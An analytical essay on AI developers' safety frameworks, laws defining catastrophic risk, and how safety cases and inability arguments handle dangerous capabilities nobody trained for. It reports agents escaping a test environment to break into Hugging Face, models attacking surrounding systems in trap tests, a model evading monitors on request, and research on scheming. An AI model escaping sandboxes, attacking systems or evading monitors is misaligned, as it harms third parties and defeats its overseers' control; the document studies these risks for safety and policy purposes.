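On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of testing, the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability under its framework in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

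The framework did not make clear how much development OpenAI had to stop. If a model is Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For a model that only might be Critical, the framework calls for extreme caution if OpenAI forecasts that the model will become Critical, but does not explicitly call for a halt. OpenAI let work on Astra continue where it met the new requirements. That is a reasonable reading of the framework, but the company was writing the requirements while deciding what they allowed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had warned that OpenAI still had not specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

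OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tried smaller runs and gathered evidence about how the models behaved.

The break-in at Hugging Face was as much a reason for this as Astra's test results were. Astra played no part in the break-in, and OpenAI had never rated an earlier model Critical, the level at which its framework requires safeguards throughout development. So the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July were running on models below that threshold. Even with a sensible threshold, a developer can suffer a serious incident with a weaker model if the model behaves badly and its test environment is insecure.

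OpenAI then acknowledged that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Before the break-in, it had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools. Under the new system, if a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is close to the halting rule in biology, and it gives on-call staff less discretion than they had in June. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

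OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model and that the safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

The safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden hacking requests in a test of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors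 when testers told it to, which weakens one of the safeguards OpenAI was relying on.

OpenAI did not say in any of these announcements whether it had trained Astra to hack, but its framework would have imposed the same requirements either way.

### The definitions in law

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control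 of its developer or user.

This definition depends on whether a risk was foreseeable, not on what the developer intended. If nobody could have foreseen a capability, the danger it creates is arguably not a catastrophic risk under the Act, so the developer has no duty to plan for it. The Act does not specify who must be able to foresee the risk, or with what information. Courts might borrow the standard from negligence law and ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. However, developers must report some incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, whether or not they could have predicted them.

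In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a more detailed rule in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. A developer would have answered for harm done by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better precautions could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions covered much of the law of negligence. Amendments in early 2026 replaced that text with a definition close to California's, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

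The European Union's AI Act gives the developer's purpose more weight, at least for AI systems built for particular uses. An *intended purpose* is the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a company cannot rely on a private intention that contradicts its sales material. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Unlike the preamble to the EU's product liability directive, this definition does not mention lawful behaviour, so it can more easily cover crime.

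A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act regulates the most capable ones through *systemic risk*. A systemic risk is specific to these models' advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and could spread widely. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Providers must assess and reduce such risks whether or not they intended the capability.

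The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. It is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks their model could create. They must run open-ended tests that could reveal unexpected behaviour or emergent properties, and estimate when a future model will reach a higher level of risk. OpenAI planned to do much of this in 2023 but left it out of its own framework two years later.

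### Objections to the frameworks

Critics object that a company working from a list will miss capabilities it did not expect. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, arguing that the problem needed society-wide solutions. A critic replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for action by society does not excuse the company from acting as well. OpenAI has since covered harmful manipulation again, in a separate document published in May 2026 on how it meets its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026).

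Defenders of lists can reply that nobody can write a test for a danger they have not imagined, and that many surprising skills would lead to familiar harms. For example, if a model finds a new way to break into computers, a developer with a hacking threshold has a reason to respond. This reply works well for skills that appear earlier or turn out stronger than expected, but it does little to address an entirely new kind of harm, which only open-ended testing or experience is likely to reveal.

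A vague threshold also lets people look at the same results and disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a well-defended browser that lacked some of the usual defences, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether these results amount to exploiting "many hardened" systems depends on how one defines "many" and "hardened".

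OpenAI resolved that doubt in favour of caution, but in an earlier dispute an unclear rule helped its defence. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 and its own commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking but had not added the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The framework mentions that ability when it describes the risk, but not when it lists the safeguards, so each side had some support in the text.

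Exact thresholds are hard to rely on because models become too capable for the tests, as Astra did with ExploitBench. Numerical thresholds can also be disputed. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's October estimate for Anthropic used a later baseline, but its wide range shows how hard such a rate is to measure. A practical compromise would be for companies to keep the general threshold and commit in advance to applying safeguards at particular test scores, unless they publish a good reason not to.

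Developers judge themselves, which may be the most serious weakness of these frameworks. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it, although the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the risk reports. In American biology, by contrast, the 2026 policy has an independent body recommend whether to fund risky work.

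Companies can reply that outsiders lack the knowledge and access to make these decisions quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let more people check their work. Anthropic shows its unredacted reports to at least 200 employees. It must also get an outside review if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. These checks make it harder to hide a bad result, but none gives outsiders the power to stop a release.

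Finally, a company can rewrite its commitments. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. Under earlier versions, it promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In the current version, Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the second on its own. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have stronger safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also dropped a promise, in its 2025 rewrite, not to release a model that posed more than a "medium risk".

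Anthropic defends its change by arguing that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. The argument has some force, but every leading developer could use it, and if they all did, nobody would pause. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra shows that a company can pause alone for a few weeks and still release a leading model, but not that a company would accept a year-long pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

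Developers have to rewrite their frameworks sometimes, since a company writing one in 2023 could hardly have anticipated agents that break out of their tests. A change is much more suspicious if a company makes it just as a model is about to cross a threshold. SB 53 helps outsiders notice such changes, because it requires developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But both OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate documents for their legal obligations, so a promise made only in a voluntary framework may not be enforceable under that law.

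## What a safety case must say about capabilities nobody aimed for

The rules in a developer's safety framework may be wrong, even if the developer follows them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that a developer writing a safety case also has to justify the rules, for example by showing why a model below every capability threshold is safe enough to release. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

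### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks". Nobody can test that directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mostly either splits a broad claim into parts, such as one claim for each kind of attack, or replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test. For example, "the model is bad at finding flaws" becomes "the model failed these flaw-finding exercises". Splitting a claim works only if the parts cover all of it, and replacing it works only if the test resembles reality. The developer has to state and defend these assumptions too.

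Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Companies in hazardous industries had traditionally shown their equipment was safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not make companies think about the safety of the whole system. In 1988, a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and in 1992 Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore installations. The method also spread to aviation, and by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases that used the same standard type of diagram.

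### When a system has no intended function

Engineers in these industries usually know what their system is for. A car engineer can write down what an emergency brake should do and then ask how it could go wrong. The automotive standard ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a car might brake hard on a motorway because its design is not good enough to stop the camera from mistaking the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle.

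ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because they trust a lane-keeping system to drive the car. ISO's general safety guidance, Guide 51, defines such misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Engineers therefore have to plan for some uses they do not want, as manufacturers do under product liability law. But they still need to know the intended use to identify misuse. ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards, so it is little help with deliberate attackers.

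A general-purpose model has no intended function in this sense. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover a model's capabilities after training it. If the model's specification never mentioned hacking, then hacking does not violate it, and a model that writes an exploit on request is working as its user wanted.

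*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) starts from the outcomes a developer must prevent, such as terrorists using the model to make a biological weapon. The developer then asks how the model could help bring about each one, whether or not anyone intended it to have the capabilities involved.

A developer could restore an intended function by releasing its model for only one purpose, such as translating medical leaflets. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases for more capable models may need to be this narrow. But the developer would then have to show how it prevents other uses, which again requires knowing what the model can do.

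### The inability argument

The simplest safety case for a model is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model could not do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues set out the general form of this argument, and Goemans and colleagues developed it in detail for hacking.

The developer first describes a threat, including who would attack, what they would target and how. In one of Goemans and colleagues' examples, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then tests at least the easiest threats, assuming that a model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones. This is risky because a model may fail at something people find easy and succeed at something they find hard.

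Testing the model on a real power station would be dangerous, so the developer chooses proxy tasks. For hacking, these are often exercises in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. The developer also needs to know how people would score without the model. If the model lets a novice perform like a trained apprentice, it has made the novice more dangerous. Goemans and colleagues warn that testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly, and that scores on separate tasks may not reveal what it can do when it combines its skills.

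A model's failure on a test means little if the testers hardly tried to elicit the capability, so they should put in at least as much effort as the attackers they have described. If those attackers are a government's hackers, testers should use the best known prompts and tools and fine-tune the model on examples of success. Clymer and colleagues consider this kind of fine-tuning the best available evidence of inability, since a model that still fails after being shown what to do probably lacks the skill. But fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a skill the model has, because there are too few examples or because the model would do the task differently from the people who wrote them.

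Poor elicitation can hide a skill completely. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared models on 41 flaws from ExploitBench. When every model ran in the same testing software, only Mythos Preview took full control of the target, succeeding on 21 flaws. One other model took full control on two flaws, but only in proprietary software that helped it work through the task. A safety case based on the standard runs would have missed that model's ability to take full control.

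The developer must then add a margin to its estimate, because the model may improve after the test and users may find better ways of using it. If the estimate is still below the danger level, the developer can conclude that the model cannot carry out this threat for a stated period. The developer repeats the argument for every other threat on its list, and must also show that the remaining small risks do not add up to a large one.

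### How much margin is enough

Suppose Developer B considers a model dangerous if it could score 60 on a hacking test. B's model scores 42. B adds 8 points because attackers might get more out of the model than its testers did, and 6 for the progress it expects before the next test in six months. The total is 56, which is 4 points below the danger level, so B concludes that the model is safe to use until the next test.

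But then B updates the model, and it improves by 10 points more than the trend implied.

| | Expected progress | Progress with an extra gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the last test | 42 | 42 |
| Expected progress | 6 | 6 |
| Progress beyond the trend | 0 | 10 |
| What B's testers would now measure | 48 | 58 |
| Allowance for weak elicitation | 8 | 8 |
| What a determined attacker might achieve | 56 | 66 |

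The model may now be well above the danger level, so B's argument fails. But B might not notice even if it reran the test, because its testers would measure 58. Anyone who compared that score with 60 and forgot the elicitation allowance would think the model was still safe.

A surprise of this size is quite plausible. If 6 points are six months of progress, the extra 10 points put the model ten months ahead of the trend. That is within Epoch AI's range for Mythos Preview in hacking. Even its central estimate of seven months would take B's total to 63, which is enough to make the argument fail. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws. With two hours for each flaw, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 as intended, and Mythos Preview exploited 157.

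B could allow for an extra 10 points from the start, but then only models that scored below 36 would pass. B would have to restrict its present model, even though that model is probably harmless. The danger level is also uncertain. If criminals could do serious damage with a model that scores 55, B's original total of 56 was already too high.

Anthropic found it hard to choose a margin. Its first policy set a fixed sixfold buffer, but in 2024 the company replaced this with informal estimates of future progress because testing methods were not good enough to justify a precise figure. Buhl and colleagues suggest stating what the margin covers, such as a year of better prompting and a set amount of extra training, and writing a new safety case once those limits are reached. B could do this by testing every update and declaring its argument void if any version scores above 48. It would then have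 to stop relying on the argument when a version scored 58, even though 58 is below the danger level.

### Defeaters and incomplete lists

A finding that undermines a claim in a safety case is called a defeater. B's unexpected gain is a defeater because it shows that the model may have become dangerous. Other defeaters only weaken the evidence of safety. If B learns that its testers forgot to give the model a web browser, the model may still be safe, but the score of 42 is no longer good evidence that it is. The developer should look for defeaters itself and either answer each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

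In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that to cause such harm, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation well enough. Tests suggested that Gemini could not meet both requirements.

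Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and naming some of its defeaters, but objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They also doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The fault got through without anyone hiding it, because the update went out through a trusted channel and the usual checks missed it. A scheming model with similar access might cause severe harm if just one bad change passed the checks.

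The CrowdStrike example also shows how hard it is to prove that a list of hazards is complete. DeepMind had considered how a model might deceive people, but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether its safety case was also meant to cover harm from ordinary mistakes. DeepMind's tests may be good evidence about the threats it considered, but they cannot show that it considered every important one.

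Goemans and colleagues divide all cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones so that their list has no gaps. But a developer cannot test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so Goemans and colleagues propose watching for novel attacks after release. They acknowledge that the harm could happen before anyone responds, and they call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases.

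ISO 21448 deals with a similar problem in cars. Engineers look for unknown hazardous situations, often by driving many miles in varied conditions, until they have good reason to think that few remain. Developers can test models on a wide range of tasks in the same way, but the results give less assurance than they may seem to. If 3,000 randomly chosen uses of a model reveal no new kind of harm, developers can be about 95 percent confident that such harms occur in fewer than one use in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 harmful ones. This estimate also holds only if the sample resembles real use, including use by criminals looking for something the developer missed.

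### Safety cases during use

Because the list will probably be incomplete, the developer has to keep revising the safety case after release. Buhl and colleagues recommend updating it regularly and whenever something important changes, such as when users find a new way around the safeguards. Goemans and colleagues would also require a plan for taking the model offline quickly if the argument fails. They note that companies have strong financial reasons not to carry out such a plan.

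A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot take the model offline, since other people have copies. Its safety case therefore has to allow for everything users might add to the model for as long as the model is useful. B's allowance of 6 points for six months would not be enough.

Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases begin too late. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of the decisions they made throughout its development as well as its final tests. AI developers have tended to test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. They would make a better safety case by starting before training and explaining which dangerous capabilities they expected, what they did to prevent them and how well this worked.

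Even a well-maintained inability argument eventually fails as models become more capable. Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that models would cross dangerous capability thresholds, and the best models have now done so for hacking. To release Astra, OpenAI had to argue that its safeguards were good enough, because it could not argue that the model was unable to hack. Inability arguments remain useful for weaker models and for skills that the best models lack.

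### Whether the developer's intention counts as evidence

If developers have to explain their training decisions, their aims could become part of the evidence. A developer's aim to train a skill is a good reason to expect the model to have it, and this affects how much a test result proves.

Suppose a test detects exploit-writing skill in 80 percent of the models that have it and never reports it in a model that does not. Developer A trained its model to write exploits and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it succeeded. B did not train for the skill and puts the chance at 30 percent. Both models pass the test, meaning that it finds no such skill. The chance that A's model has the skill anyway is

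(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2) = 44 percent.

For B's model, the same calculation gives about 8 percent. To be as confident as B, A would need a test that misses the skill only about 2 percent of the time. A developer that aimed for a dangerous skill therefore has to test more thoroughly before it can claim its model lacks the skill.

It is much harder to justify testing less on the grounds that nobody aimed for the skill. B needs evidence for its 30 percent, and what B wanted the model to learn is not evidence of what it learned. The best guide is how often similar models acquired the skill without anyone training them for it. For hacking, that record is discouraging. Opus 5 became good at writing exploits even though Anthropic had avoided training it on cybersecurity tasks. A developer that skipped the test because it had not aimed for hacking would have missed this ability.

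A record of what went into the training is better evidence than a statement of intent. If B filtered texts about biological weapons out of its data, reviewers can check the filter and will have some reason to expect the model to know less about such weapons, whatever B's motive for filtering. B would still have to test the model, since filtered models can use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

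A developer's plans also affect how long its argument stays valid. Barrett and colleagues observe that some abilities that would make scheming possible are useful in products, so developers are trying to improve them. In its safety case, DeepMind did not explain when the argument would expire. If a company plans to reward a skill in its next round of training, it should not assume that the skill will keep improving at the old rate. B's allowance of 6 points would then be too small, even if its estimate of the current model's ability was correct.

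### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and it exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The design flaws behind the fire were decades old.

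The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, wrote in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that it was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

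In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. The Royal Air Force crews and engineers who knew the aircraft best had not helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. He described military safety cases in general as "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers argued that equipment was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. He wanted to rename them "risk cases".

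AI developers could make the same mistake about a capability they did not aim for. "We never trained it to hack" can reassure a team, just as 30 years of flying reassured the people responsible for the Nimrod. Neither is a good reason to stop looking for hazards, even if the team's statement is true.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2014 mailing-list message, *Fwd: NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, that better reviewing cannot make up for inadequate methods of analysis. This is a serious objection to AI safety cases, because nobody has a reliable method for finding every dangerous capability in a model.

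Defending safety cases in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that Leveson gives the Nimrod disaster too much weight and that published data, including data from the North Sea, do not support her criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers always write safety cases at the end of development, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence either way, because accidents that did not happen are hard to measure.

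Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a risk case, arguing that the model is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases and have been rejected by authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence. But this does not show that using both would fail. Barrett and colleagues did something similar when they wrote three arguments against DeepMind's safety case. They also recommend that reviewers list the dangers themselves before reading the developer's list, so that they don't repeat its omissions.

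Developers can also reduce bias by setting their allowances before they test. Suppose B's model had scored 47 instead of 42. With the same allowances, the total would be 61, and the model would fail. Someone might then suggest that 6 points for weak elicitation would be enough, instead of 8, which would bring the total down to 59 and let the model pass. The change might be reasonable, but B would be making it because of the result. If B had published the allowances in advance, it would have to explain the change to people who do not need the model to pass.
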